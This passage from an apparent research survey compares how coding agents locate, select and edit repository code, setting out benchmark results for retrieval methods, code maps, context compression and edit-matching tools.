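In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted 1,300 bugs in six Java projects. They gave the agent each bug's type and location and asked it to write a test that exposes the bug. This removes most of the localisation problem, but the agent still has to work out which objects to create and which calls to make so that the program reaches the faulty line in the right state.

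The researchers created one type of bug by reversing or weakening a condition. They grouped 400 cases of it by how many different functions run in a test that exposes the bug, and gave the agents a list of those functions.

| Agent | 1–40 functions | 41–70 | 71–120 | 121–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 80% | 76% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 76% | 68% | 56% | 40% |
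| DeepSeek-V3.2 in OpenHands | 64% | 56% | 44% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 in OpenCode | 60% | 56% | 40% | 28% |
| Devstral 2 in OpenHands | 44% | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B in OpenCode | 28% | 20% | 16% | 8% |

Every agent got worse at every step. The design implies 100 cases per group, but all 24 scores are multiples of 4 points, as they would be with 25 cases. With so few cases, a gap of 4 or 8 points could easily be chance, though the best agent's 28-point drop probably isn't. Over a broader sample of 900 cases, the list of functions raised success by only 2 to 5 points, so working out which functions take part wasn't the main obstacle.

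The long cases differ from the short ones in more than length, because they come from different tests of different parts of the projects. Qi and colleagues' second comparison is closer to an experiment on code organisation. After planting a bug, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the code around it 1, 3, 5 or 10 times. The rewrites include putting a helper function between the caller and the bug, splitting a calculation between two functions, and packing several values into one object. After each rewrite, they reran the test that had exposed the bug and kept the new version only if the test still exposed it.

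| Agent | 1 rewrite | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 80% | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 72% | 60% | 57% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in OpenHands | 60% | 49% | 43% | 40% |

More than half of the loss for the two strongest agents came as the number of rewrites rose from one to three. Less direct code made their work harder even though they could run code and knew where the bug was. Not all of the added difficulty is due to layout. One of the ten kinds of rewrite, which accounts for about 14% of all rewrites in the benchmark, makes the bug appear only for rare inputs, and that would make it hard to trigger in any layout. Qi and colleagues applied the rewrites in fixed sequences, so their results can't show how much each kind contributed. They also didn't vary the number of files, and the rewrites mostly add functions and objects.

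## Which ways of finding the relevant code work best?

Agents building large features in LoLBench spent most of their turns looking for code, so a better way of finding it could save a lot of work. Most tools use one of four methods. An agent can run its own text searches, or a program can rank files by the words they share with the query, rank them by similarity of meaning, or follow a map of which code calls which.

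### Four ways to find code

*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes text search as the standard method in commercial agents such as Claude Code. The agent picks a word, runs `grep`, reads the matching lines, opens a file and picks its next word from what it has read. For the login bug, it might search for `refreshToken`, find a call to `rotate` and then search for `rotate`. A poor first guess usually wastes only a step or two. The method works poorly for shared names like `close` and for overloaded operators, as in the savings account example.

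Ranking by shared words happens in one step, without an agent. The usual formula, BM25, gives each file a score:

```
score = sum, over the words in the request, of
        rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))
```

Here `f` is how often the word occurs in the file, `L` is the file's length divided by the average length, and `k` and `b` are settings. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets `k` to 1.5 and `b` to 0.75. With these settings, a word that occurs once in a file of average length adds its rarity to the file's score. A word that occurs ten times adds 2.17 times its rarity, and no number of repeats can add more than 2.5 times. In a file twice as long, a single occurrence adds only 0.69 times. Rarity matters more, because in a common version of the formula a word found in 3 of 3,000 files counts about ten times as much as one found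 in half of them. BM25 can't find a helper function that shares no words with the request, even if the model needs it.

Embeddings can match different words with similar meanings, such as "log in" and `authenticate`. A trained model turns the request and each piece of code into long lists of numbers, and the retriever compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. But a function often needs code that does a different job from its own. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Python library PyFilesystem. The function `iteratepath`, which splits a file path into its parts, needs `normpath`, which puts a path into a standard form. The similarity between the two was 0.592. The retriever missed `normpath` because it kept only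 the five closest matches, which all scored at least 0.792.

The fourth method uses a graph. A program reads the code without running it and records functions, classes and files as points, and calls, imports and inheritance as links between them. Retrieval starts from a few points that match the request and follows the links, so it can find linked code that shares no words with the request. The rules for following links can still exclude relevant code. In the same example, a graph-based tool called RepoScope also missed `normpath`, because it only followed links from code that the function imports, and `normpath` is in the same file as the function.

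| Method | Code organisation that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Text search by an agent | Names that many classes share, overloaded operators, long chains of calls between the reported symptom and the cause |
| Ranking by shared words | Helpers and constants whose names have nothing in common with the request |
| Ranking by embeddings | Helpers that do a different job from the code that uses them, and near-copies that do the wrong job |
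| Following a graph | Links that exist only at run time (dynamic dispatch, plug-ins, settings files), and functions linked to almost everything |

### Finding the needed code isn't enough

Le-Anh and colleagues argue that retrieval tools wrongly treat code like ordinary prose and should follow its structure instead. To test this, they trained a small model to predict which functions, classes and variables a new function will use. The model considers only code in the new function's file and in the files it imports. They compared it with BM25 and embeddings on two sets of Python tasks, RepoExec (355 tasks) and DevEval (1,825), where Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote each function in a single shot.

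| Retrieval method | Needed code found, RepoExec | Needed code found, DevEval | Tasks solved, RepoExec | Tasks solved, DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 53.8% | 57.3% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| Embeddings | 54.8% | 51.8% | 19.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on dependencies | 92.2% | 88.8% | 22.0% | 16.8% |
| Trained on dependencies, plus BM25 | – | – | 23.3% | 17.3% |

The trained retriever found far more of the needed code, but the pass rate rose by about one point on RepoExec and hardly at all on DevEval. One reason may be noise, since only 11% to 16% of what it retrieved was needed. A 7-billion-parameter model may also fail for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Adding BM25 back helped a little, and Le-Anh and colleagues think this is because similar code shows how to use the helpers.

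A much simpler use of structure helped more. When BM25 ranked whole functions, classes and variables instead of 2,048-token blocks, the pass rate rose from 14.0% to 20.8% on RepoExec and from 8.5% to 16.7% on DevEval. In one failure with blocks, the retriever found a file-system object's `isdir` and `listdir` methods but not `exists`, and the model invented a method called `isfile`.

Liu and colleagues had a language model follow the calls itself, much as a developer would. Their system, DyCoder, shows the model the repository's folder structure and has it choose files, then functions to start from. For `iteratepath`, a developer might start with `parts` and `join`, see that both call `normpath`, and stop there. DyCoder also retrieves similar code by embeddings. Removing the call-following part lowered the pass rate by 14.8% of its value on average, and removing the embeddings lowered it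 by 15.9%, so the two methods find different code. DyCoder maps only the part of the graph it visits, while RepoScope needed 262 seconds to build the full graph in the PyFilesystem example.

### How much of the needed code do agents find?

Agents can correct a bad search, so they may gain less from better retrieval. To measure how well they search, *ContextBench* identifies the code that each of 1,136 bug-fixing tasks requires. The tasks cover 66 repositories in eight languages and were chosen to be hard. Annotators started from the human fix and traced the calls, inheritance and data that it depends on. They then gave GPT-5 only that code and let it try to write the fix, typically five times. If any attempt passed the tests, another annotator removed unnecessary code. If none did, new annotators traced the code again, up to two more times. The required code averages about 460 lines in four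 files per task.

A second correct fix might need different code. The researchers checked this on 82 tasks that had two working fixes, and the code they marked for the two fixes overlapped by 95% on average.

Five agents, all using GPT-5, then attempted 500 of the tasks. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, has only shell commands such as `grep`. Prometheus, the most elaborate, searches a graph of the repository.

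| Agent | Recall, files | Precision, files | F1, lines | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.2% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 60.9% | 35.2% | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 72.6% | 53.7% | 20.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73.3% | 40.0% | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 71.7% | 33.6% | 23.1% | 51.2% |

The researchers conclude that elaborate tools may be over-engineered for finding code. The simple agent retrieved much less irrelevant material, but Prometheus solved the most tasks despite having the lowest file precision. Its four-point lead on 500 tasks may be due to chance. Still, the table gives little reason to think that less irrelevant context alone leads to more fixes.

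A comparison of four models in the simple agent also gives weak evidence that missing code hurts an agent's results more than extra code does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision (53% of the lines it retrieved were needed), but it found only 31% of the needed lines and solved the fewest tasks (36.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 59% of the needed lines with 37% precision and solved the most tasks (53.0%). The evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways.

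Before submitting a fix, each agent also had to list the code it considered essential. The researchers used this to measure how much an agent lost between opening code and using it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 also solved the fewest tasks. An agent might use a file without listing it, which would make the loss look larger than it is.

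### Plain search against a graph

Lin and colleagues compared Codex, which uses text search, with LocAgent, an agent that searches a graph of the repository. Both had to name the functions to change in 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Codex's top five guesses included every function in the human fix in 83.2% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. Codex also ranked the right file first more often (91.2% against 72.6%).

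The two agents used the same model and limits, but they differ in much more than the graph. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that a specialised tool can fail when the model formats its requests badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 often did this with LocAgent's tools, and LocAgent stopped on many issues until the researchers added a step to repair the requests.

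Their own study adds structure to an agent piece by piece. It uses 105 issues, most of which need changes to several files, from Ansible, Open Library and qutebrowser. Haiku 4.5 had to list the source files to change. Every agent worked in a copy of the repository with the later history removed, so that agents couldn't look up the fix.

| Set-up | F1 | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without the repository | 19.9% | 1,000 |
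| LocAgent, with its list cut to the best length | 58.6% | 1.37 million |
| Agent that explores by writing Python | 59.8% | 320,000 |
| The same, in a better harness | 67.7% | 650,000 |
| Plus tools for searching and reading files | 69.5% | 850,000 |
| Plus a map of the repository's main areas | 68.4% | 850,000 |
| Plus a specialist agent for each area | 66.4% | 1.12 million |

Nearly all the gain came from letting the model explore over many turns. The search tools added little because the model wrote equivalent searches in Python without them, and their 1.9-point gain could be chance. The map and the specialists together lowered the score by 3.1 points. Codex with a larger model, GPT-6.1-Terra, scored 75.1% with only 110,000 tokens per issue. A better model therefore helped more than any added structure, though Codex also has a different harness.

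LocAgent can only return Python files, and 18% of the needed files were of other types. Even when only Python files were counted, it scored 64.7%, compared with 71.9% for the agent with search tools.

No method predicted the exact path of more than 2% of the 175 new tests, changelog entries and other supporting files that the fixes created. Documentation was easier to find when it closely followed the code. The agent with search tools found 85% of the documentation changes in qutebrowser, where most were to a page generated from one settings file, but 29% in Ansible, where they were to guides written by hand.

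### Writing the graph into comments

Lin and colleagues also tried giving the text-searching agent some of the graph's information. Their tool, CodeAnchor, analyses the repository once and writes the links into the source files as comments, which `grep` finds like any other text. In that style, the payout function from the savings account example might look like this:

```python
# function settle
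# used by: close_savings
def settle(account, refund):
    return account.close() + refund
```

The comment points to the calling code, where a model would learn that the account is a savings account. Lin and colleagues had first offered agents an optional call-graph tool in a 20-task trial, but the agents rarely used it. Comments don't require an agent to choose to use a tool.

The comments raised the share of tasks where Codex found every function from 83.2% to 85.4% on SWE-bench Lite and from 61.9% to 63.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Codex took about 1.5 fewer steps per task but read 9% to 10% more tokens. Results also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation of the score falling by about half on 50 Lite tasks run ten times each.

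To see whether this led to more fixes, the researchers gave the same repair agent each version's list for the 80 Verified tasks on which the two had named different functions. The agent fixed 38 bugs with the plain version's list and 48 with the other version's. Ten extra fixes would be a gain of about two percentage points across all 500 tasks.

Adding links for settings and data flow to the comments didn't change accuracy on Lite, but it raised token use to 30% above the plain version. In large projects, comments that list everything a function calls can also repeat the names of popular helpers so often that they crowd the search results. Comments that listed only callers did about as well as the full version on Verified, whose repositories are larger, but on Lite they did worse than no comments and needed 55 steps instead of 35.

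### The right file but the wrong function

An agent can find the right file and still choose the wrong function. When agents in *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) named the wrong function, 44% to 58% of the mistakes were in the correct file, depending on the model and search tool. Agents tended to settle on a prominent function, such as a public entry point, before looking at the functions near it. In one case from the GitPython library, embedding search returned several helper functions, and the agent missed `Git.execute` in the same file.

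RepoNav keeps the embedding search but changes how the results are presented. It groups the matching snippets by file and shows, for each of the top files, the functions that match the query, a few that don't, and a shortlist to inspect. The agent can also request an outline of any file. Seven models used it on the 560 Python tasks in LocBench.

| Tools | All files found | All functions found |
|---|---|---|
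| Shell commands only | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| Plus embedding search | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| Plus embedding search and file outlines | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

Embedding search alone was barely better than shell commands for the stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash found all the functions in 62.5% of tasks with shell commands, 62.3% with embedding search and 68.9% with RepoNav. In a test with GPT-OSS-120B, RepoNav used about twice as many tokens as plain embedding search. Chai and colleagues didn't test whether the agents then wrote better fixes.

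RepoNav's advantage over embedding search was larger in longer files and in files with more functions. Putting all the code in one file removes the need to find the right file but makes it harder to pick the right function. An outline of the file is a low-effort way to reduce that difficulty without splitting the file.

### Five maps in one harness

*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed (Claude Code with Haiku 4.5) and gave it one of five maps of the repository. A comparison of different agents, such as Codex and LocAgent, can't isolate the effect of a graph in this way. Four of the maps showed, respectively, where code is defined, which functions call which, which files import which, and what the comments say. The fifth combined all four. The agent did four jobs: finding the faulty file for a Linux kernel bug, fixing issues from SWE-bench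 Pro, patching security holes, and writing a test that reproduces a bug.

| Map | Faulty file in top 10 | Issue fixed | Hole patched | Bug reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 49.0% | 28.9% | 44.7% |
| Definitions | 75.7% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 45.3% |
| Calls | 77.0% | 46.2% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Imports | 75.7% | 49.4% | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Comments | 77.0% | 44.3% | 31.3% | 47.2% |
| All four | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 47.8% |

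The combined map has the clearest result. On the Linux bugs, the agent with this map found 17 faulty files that the plain agent missed, and it found every file that the plain agent found. With each of the other maps, the agent also found 17 files that the plain agent missed, but it missed 9 to 11 that the plain agent found. That net gain could be chance, since each agent ran only once per task. In the other three jobs, the maps made no consistent difference. When an agent with a map failed on a SWE-bench Pro issue that the plain agent fixed, it had usually edited the right files but written a wrong fix.

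The maps also cut token use by 25% to 39% on the Linux bugs and by 17% to 26% on SWE-bench Pro, because the agents opened fewer files. Part of that saving may come from the instructions, because Sepidband and colleagues told the agents to use the maps and, on repair tasks, forced one map query before the agent could read any file. Agents that wrote tests used slightly more tokens with every map than without one.

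Two of the Linux bugs show how a call graph can help and where it can fail. In one, the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive because of a fault two layers down, in the code that sends requests over the network. The call graph led to that code. The plain agent hadn't found it after 42 actions, and the maps of definitions and imports led only to files in the network drive's own folder. In the other, a WiFi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The driver loads its firmware through an indirect call that was missing from the graph, so the agent with the call graph ended up in the power-management code. The plain agent's keyword search ranked the driver's file first.

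### When does structure help?

An agent that searches text can also follow the structure of the code. When it reads `savings.py`, it sees the import of `Money` and can open `money.py` next, just as it could by following a graph. This is probably why a separate graph adds so little in most of these tests. A single-shot model can't open more files, so someone has to choose the linked code for it. Even for such models, Le-Anh and colleagues found in their tests that cutting files along function boundaries helped more than choosing the right functions.

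A prebuilt graph is most likely to help when reading the code doesn't reveal the next step. In the network drive bug, for example, the words in the bug report had little to do with the file that needed fixing, and the route there ran through several calls. Finding callers is another example, because a function's own file usually doesn't show what calls it, and a text search is little help if the name is common. In their case studies, Lin and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from links from a function to its callers and to the class that contains it, since agents can trace the functions it calls without help.

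A handful of individual cases suggest that code structure helps most when the request shares few words with the code that needs changing. Sepidband and colleagues sorted the wins and losses by cause after seeing the results. A stronger test would group tasks by word overlap beforehand and check whether the gain from using a graph grows as the overlap shrinks.

Until someone runs that test, text search is a sensible default for an agent. Caller comments and file outlines add little overhead. A full graph is easier to justify in a codebase like the Linux kernel, where a symptom can appear several layers away from its cause.

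## How much code should a model be shown, and in what form?

After finding the right file, a coding tool must still select how much of it to put in the prompt. The file may have 2,000 lines, with the bug in only 20 of them. The tool can show the whole file, cut the parts that look unimportant, or replace them with an outline or a summary. A shorter prompt costs less and contains less irrelevant code, but it may leave out a line that the fix depends on, or the exact text that the model has to quote to make an edit.

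### Whole files, outlines or only the edited code

Sam-Bodden tested this on all 71 SWE-bench Verified issues whose human fix changes more than one file, minus one whose human fix failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each fix in a single shot from oracle files, which came in one of three forms:

- the whole files
- the code that the human fix edits, plus an outline of the rest (class skeletons and function signatures, which give a function's name and inputs but not its code)
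- the code that the human fix edits, with most of the rest deleted

| Context | Issues fixed | Average context (tokens) | Context tokens per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Edited code plus outlines | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Edited code only | 25 of 70 (35.7%) | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The last column divides all the context tokens, including those spent on failed attempts, by the number of fixes.

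Outlines didn't help, although Sam-Bodden had predicted before collecting any data that they would. The model fixed six issues with the edited code alone that it missed with outlines, and four with outlines that it missed with the edited code alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The edited code did better against whole files, by seven issues to one, but that difference isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.07), and part of it may come from the hint that the shortened versions give about where to edit. The saving in tokens is much clearer, since whole files used almost five times as much context per fix as the edited code, with no sign of better results.

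In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden added a list of the calls that the edited functions make, averaging about 215 tokens. The model fixed 26 issues with the list and 23 without it, again too small a difference to show an effect.

### The same prompt can give a different result

The follow-up also repeated the edited-code condition with identical prompts. The model fixed 23 issues instead of 25, and the outcome changed on six of the 70, or about 9%. Sam-Bodden had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0, so in theory the model always picked the most likely token. But rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. This can change which token the model picks, and one different token can change everything after it.

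Other researchers found similar noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web development, results flipped between two runs at temperature 0 on 11.5% of tasks for one model and 12.7% for another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had agents make 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran the full benchmark ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature, and the best and worst pass rates for a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

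Many flips cancel out. If 10% of outcomes on a 500-issue benchmark flip, and each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, the total typically moves by about seven issues (the square root of the 50 flips), or 1.4 percentage points. A method that beats another by one or two points in a single run may therefore be no better.

### Can a summary replace the code?

Sam-Bodden also tested whether a written summary gives a model enough information to work with the code. The test used 15 classes from the Python projects seaborn, pylint and pytest. Each class had three questions about its behaviour, drawn from the project's own tests. Sonnet 4.6 read one version of the class and answered the questions, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

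| What the model read | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,124 | 27 of 45 |
| Signatures and the programmers' descriptions | 212 | 6 of 45 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 of 45 |
| Summary by a 3-billion-parameter model | 180 | 4 of 45 |

When given a summary, the model never correctly answered a question that it got wrong from the source. A better summariser made no difference, but both summarisers were limited to 180 tokens, and longer summaries might keep more detail. In the savings account example, "Closes the account and pays out the balance with a bonus" is a fair summary of `close`, but it omits the size of the bonus and the rounding.

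### Choosing files under a fixed budget

Sam-Bodden's tool was told in advance which code to show. Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Skip the Compressor*. They took 300 recent Python issues from 300 repositories and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 write one patch for each.

The paper's own method prompts the model twice, independently, to list the files that must change, showing it only a list of file paths. Files that appear in both answers are included in the prompt in full. The model can then request up to four text searches, which add short excerpts from other files. The size of the resulting context was the token budget for every other method on the same issue. It averaged 13,800 tokens for GPT-5.6 and 27,100 for Opus 5.

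| Context | Files to edit that it includes (GPT-5.6) | Patches that apply (GPT-5.6) | Issues fixed (GPT-5.6) | Issues fixed (Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files named by the model, plus excerpts | 79.0% | 98.0% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Whole functions, ranked by SweRank | 71.7% | 97.3% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Lines cut by SWE-Pruner | 77.4% | 93.0% | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Blocks cut by LongCodeZip | 72.2% | 89.7% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
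| Tokens cut by LLMLingua-2 | 78.3% | 70.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| Whole files, ranked by BM25 | 49.8% | 95.7% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Chunks, ranked by BM25 | 58.3% | 86.7% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Files from the human fix | 97.0% | 97.7% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| No code | 0% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |

BM25, which ranks code by its similarity to the issue, often missed the files to edit. On more than a quarter of the issues, the chunks it selected included no part of any file that needed changing, because tests and documentation shared more words with the issue than those files did.

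LLMLingua-2, which cuts tokens, kept about as many of the right files as the whole-file method, but only 17.5% of its lines matched the original. A patch has to quote the lines around a change, and it doesn't apply if those lines aren't in the file. In one issue, some error messages in the packaging tool Twine lacked the `f` that tells Python to fill in the variables in a string. LLMLingua-2 deleted other `f`s and quotation marks from the same file, and GPT-5.6 wrote a patch for a line that didn't exist.

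To isolate this effect, Yang and colleagues deleted 20% of the tokens from every line of the contexts their own method produced. The share of patches that applied fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, and the share of issues fixed fell by 9.7 percentage points. They then used LongCodeZip, which rarely cuts within a line, to shorten the files their method had chosen. GPT-5.6 fixed 44.7% of the issues, about the same as with their own method. They recommend choosing the files well and then, if the context still needs shortening, cutting whole lines.

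The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. Most of the scores come from one patch per issue, and a second patch changed the outcome on 8.7% to 18.9% of issues, depending on the method.

### Why both results can be right

Sam-Bodden's model did at least as well without most of the file, while Yang and colleagues got the best results from whole files. For every issue, Sam-Bodden checked that the prompt contained each line the human fix changes, in its original wording. Yang and colleagues' shortened contexts had no such guarantee, and they failed when the right lines were missing or altered.

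Showing a model a whole file avoids the risk of picking the wrong part of it. The whole-file contexts contained every line changed by the human fix on 70% of the GPT-5.6 issues, compared with 39% for SweRank's whole functions. SweRank still fixed almost as many issues, so whole files seem to add little when a good tool picks the functions. If a developer already knows which function is wrong, pasting that function and the imports it needs is probably enough for a single-shot model. If the developer knows only which file is wrong, pasting the whole file is safer. In both cases, the code has to be copied exactly.

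### Cutting lines as an agent reads

An agent usually has to read before it knows what matters. In runs of mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, found that reading files and search results took up 76.1% of the tokens. Their tool shortens this material before it reaches the agent. It works in four steps:

1. The agent requests a file or a search and can add a question, such as "How is authentication handled?"
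2. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters scores every token of the result for how relevant it is to the question.
3. The tool averages the scores over each line and keeps the lines above a set threshold.
4. The agent sees only those lines. If it didn't ask a question, it gets the full text.

On the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 70.6% to 72.0%, and its average tokens per issue fell by 23%. GLM-4.6's pass rate rose from 55.4% to 56.6%, and its tokens fell by 38%. Sonnet 4.5's gain is seven extra fixes, about what a rerun alone could produce, so the evidence is much stronger for the token savings than for the higher pass rate.

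Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of shortening the context, using the same agent on 50 of the issues. The agent fixed 62% with no shortening, 64% with SWE-Pruner, 56% with summaries written by the model, 54% with either LLMLingua-2 or LongCodeZip, and 50% with chunks retrieved by embeddings. SWE-Pruner's two-point lead over no shortening is a difference of one issue.

SWE-Pruner did worse in the single-shot comparison by Yang and colleagues, where Opus 5 couldn't go back for missing lines. Its fix rate was 7.3 percentage points lower than with whole files. An agent can go back for missing lines, but that may add steps. On questions about three repositories, GLM-4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps with SWE-Pruner, although it still used fewer tokens overall.

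### Finding the smallest context that works

SWE-Pruner keeps lines that look relevant to a question, but a fix can depend on code that seems unrelated to the bug. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, give an example from the plotting library Matplotlib, where a bug on Macs produced the wrong image resolution. The useful line, in a function that handles resizing, showed how to calculate the display's scale. GPT-5.2 fixed the bug when the shortened context kept that line, but failed when either of two tools removed it.

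To find out which code a fix needs, the researchers started from bugs with known fixes. They split the retrieved code into segments, such as methods and class headers, and tried different combinations until they found one from which Qwen3-Coder-30B could write a working fix. Then they removed files, functions and blocks of lines until any further cut would have left fewer than half of the model's attempts passing the tests.

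This worked for 3,157 of 10,000 sampled bugs. On average, the retrieved code had about 50 segments, and the model needed about four of them (8.4% of all segments). It needed type definitions most often, at 39.2%, and general helper functions least often, at 7.2%. These figures cover only bugs this model could fix, and a different model might need different code.

Jia and colleagues then trained a small model, SWEzze, to predict which segments would survive this process, given only the issue and the suspected location of the bug. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, with a pipeline that first finds the suspected location and then collects related code around it. The table shows the share of issues fixed with different amounts of that related code.

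| Related code in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 38.6% | 52.4% |
| All of it | 47.8% | 40.0% | 53.2% |
| Shortened by SWE-Pruner | 46.6% | 38.4% | 54.0% |
| Shortened by LongCodeZip | 47.6% | 39.8% | 56.8% |
| Shortened by SWEzze | 52.2% | 42.0% | 57.8% |

SWEzze cut the related code to about a sixth of its length and the total tokens by 52% to 71%. The paper's main reported improvement of 5.0% to 9.2% is relative, and equals 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points compared with using the full text. The two larger gains, of 22 and 23 issues, are bigger than rerun noise would usually produce.

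Including all the related code was only 0.8 to 1.6 points better than including none. This fits Sam-Bodden's finding that the code around an edit adds little once the model knows where to edit, but SWEzze's results suggest that a few well-chosen pieces of code can help.

Jia and colleagues also read 30 cases in which GPT-5.2 fixed the bug with the full text but not with a shortened version. In 17, the cuts had broken up the structure of the code. In eight, the tool had failed to distinguish similar pieces of code, often overridden methods like `close`. In the other five, it had kept code that misled the model.

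### Placing a function inside the code that calls it

Another option is to rearrange the code instead of cutting it. *In Line with Context* does this for writing new functions. The model first writes a draft, and the tool then copies the draft into each function that calls it. If the task were to write `settle`, the prompt might contain this:

```python
# a caller, as it stands in the repository
def close_savings(customer):
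    payout = settle(customer.savings, customer.refund)
    send(customer, payout.cents)

# the same caller with the draft of settle placed inside
def close_savings(customer):
    result = customer.savings.close() + customer.refund
    payout = result
    send(customer, payout.cents)
```

The tool replaces the function's parameters with the values that the caller passes in, and turns `return` into an assignment to `result`. This shows the model that the account is a savings account and that the result needs a `cents` field. The tool also adds the repository functions that the draft calls, or that have similar names. The prompt includes a note on how far to trust the draft, based on how predictable it is to a small model.

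With the full approach, DeepSeek-V3's code on the DevEval tasks had an average similarity of 70.5 out of 100 to the original code, compared with 66.2 with a basic prompt. Without the copying step, the score was 66.0, so adding the callers and the called functions separately did not help. The approach also requires the model to write the function twice.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers scored similarity to the original instead of running tests. They avoided tests because environment problems made the results fluctuate. The share of exact matches barely changed (11.6% versus 11.5%).

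### Edits that miss their target

A model can understand a bug and still fail to change the file. Many agents edit by giving the old text and the new text, and a tool searches the file for the old text. According to *AT-AT* (2026), the edit tool in the coding agent OpenCode rejects the edit if it finds no match or more than one. A single wrong space can prevent a match. If `Account` and `SavingsAccount` were in one file, `def close(self):` would match a line in both classes, so the model would have to quote the next line as well.

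These errors don't always come from a misunderstanding. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) built edits of this kind from answers known to be correct, and 11 of 97 still failed because the quoted text appeared more than once. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that agents hit the "not found" error more often in runs that ended without a fix, although harder tasks may cause both the errors and the failed runs.

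Outlines can make failed edits more common. Sam-Bodden's model had to retry its edits on 24 of 70 issues when the prompt contained outlines, compared with 11 when it contained whole files. Outlines contain text that isn't in the real file, and if a model copies that text into an edit, the edit won't match the file.

Some tools accept approximate matches. The agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine methods in turn, from an exact match to comparing only the first and last lines of a block. This allows many edits that would otherwise fail, but it can also change the wrong code. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this trade-off by applying 640 edits with known correct results to real Python files, after re-indenting each file or shifting its lines.

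| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Wrong place, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The remaining edits failed with an error, which an agent can see and correct. An edit in the wrong place is more dangerous because the agent carries on as if the edit had worked. Approximate matching put 39% of edits in the wrong place when each edit had several parts, because each part had less text to match.

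### Editing by function name

*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit code without quoting the existing text. Its tools parse each file into a tree, so the agent can read or replace a function such as `SavingsAccount.close` by name. Reading a function by name returns all of it, while opening a large file without naming anything returns a list of signatures. The agent can also insert or remove functions, and the tool rejects any edit that would leave invalid syntax. To delete a 44-line function, the agent gives its name instead of repeating all 44 lines.

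The researchers compared these tools with the usual text-based ones, using the same kind of agent on SWE-bench Verified. Costs are for all 500 issues.

| Model | Pass rate, text | Pass rate, names | Cost, text | Cost, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | $574 | $462 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | $151 | $102 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | $41 | $57 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | $365 | $321 |
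| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | $56 | $46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | $2.36 | $1.46 |

For four of the six models, the pass rate changed by less than two points, which could be noise. GPT-5 Nano gained far more, and the number of issues on which it submitted no patch fell from 233 with text tools to 36 with the new tools. It cost more with the new tools because it kept working instead of stopping without a patch. The other models cost 12% to 38% less.

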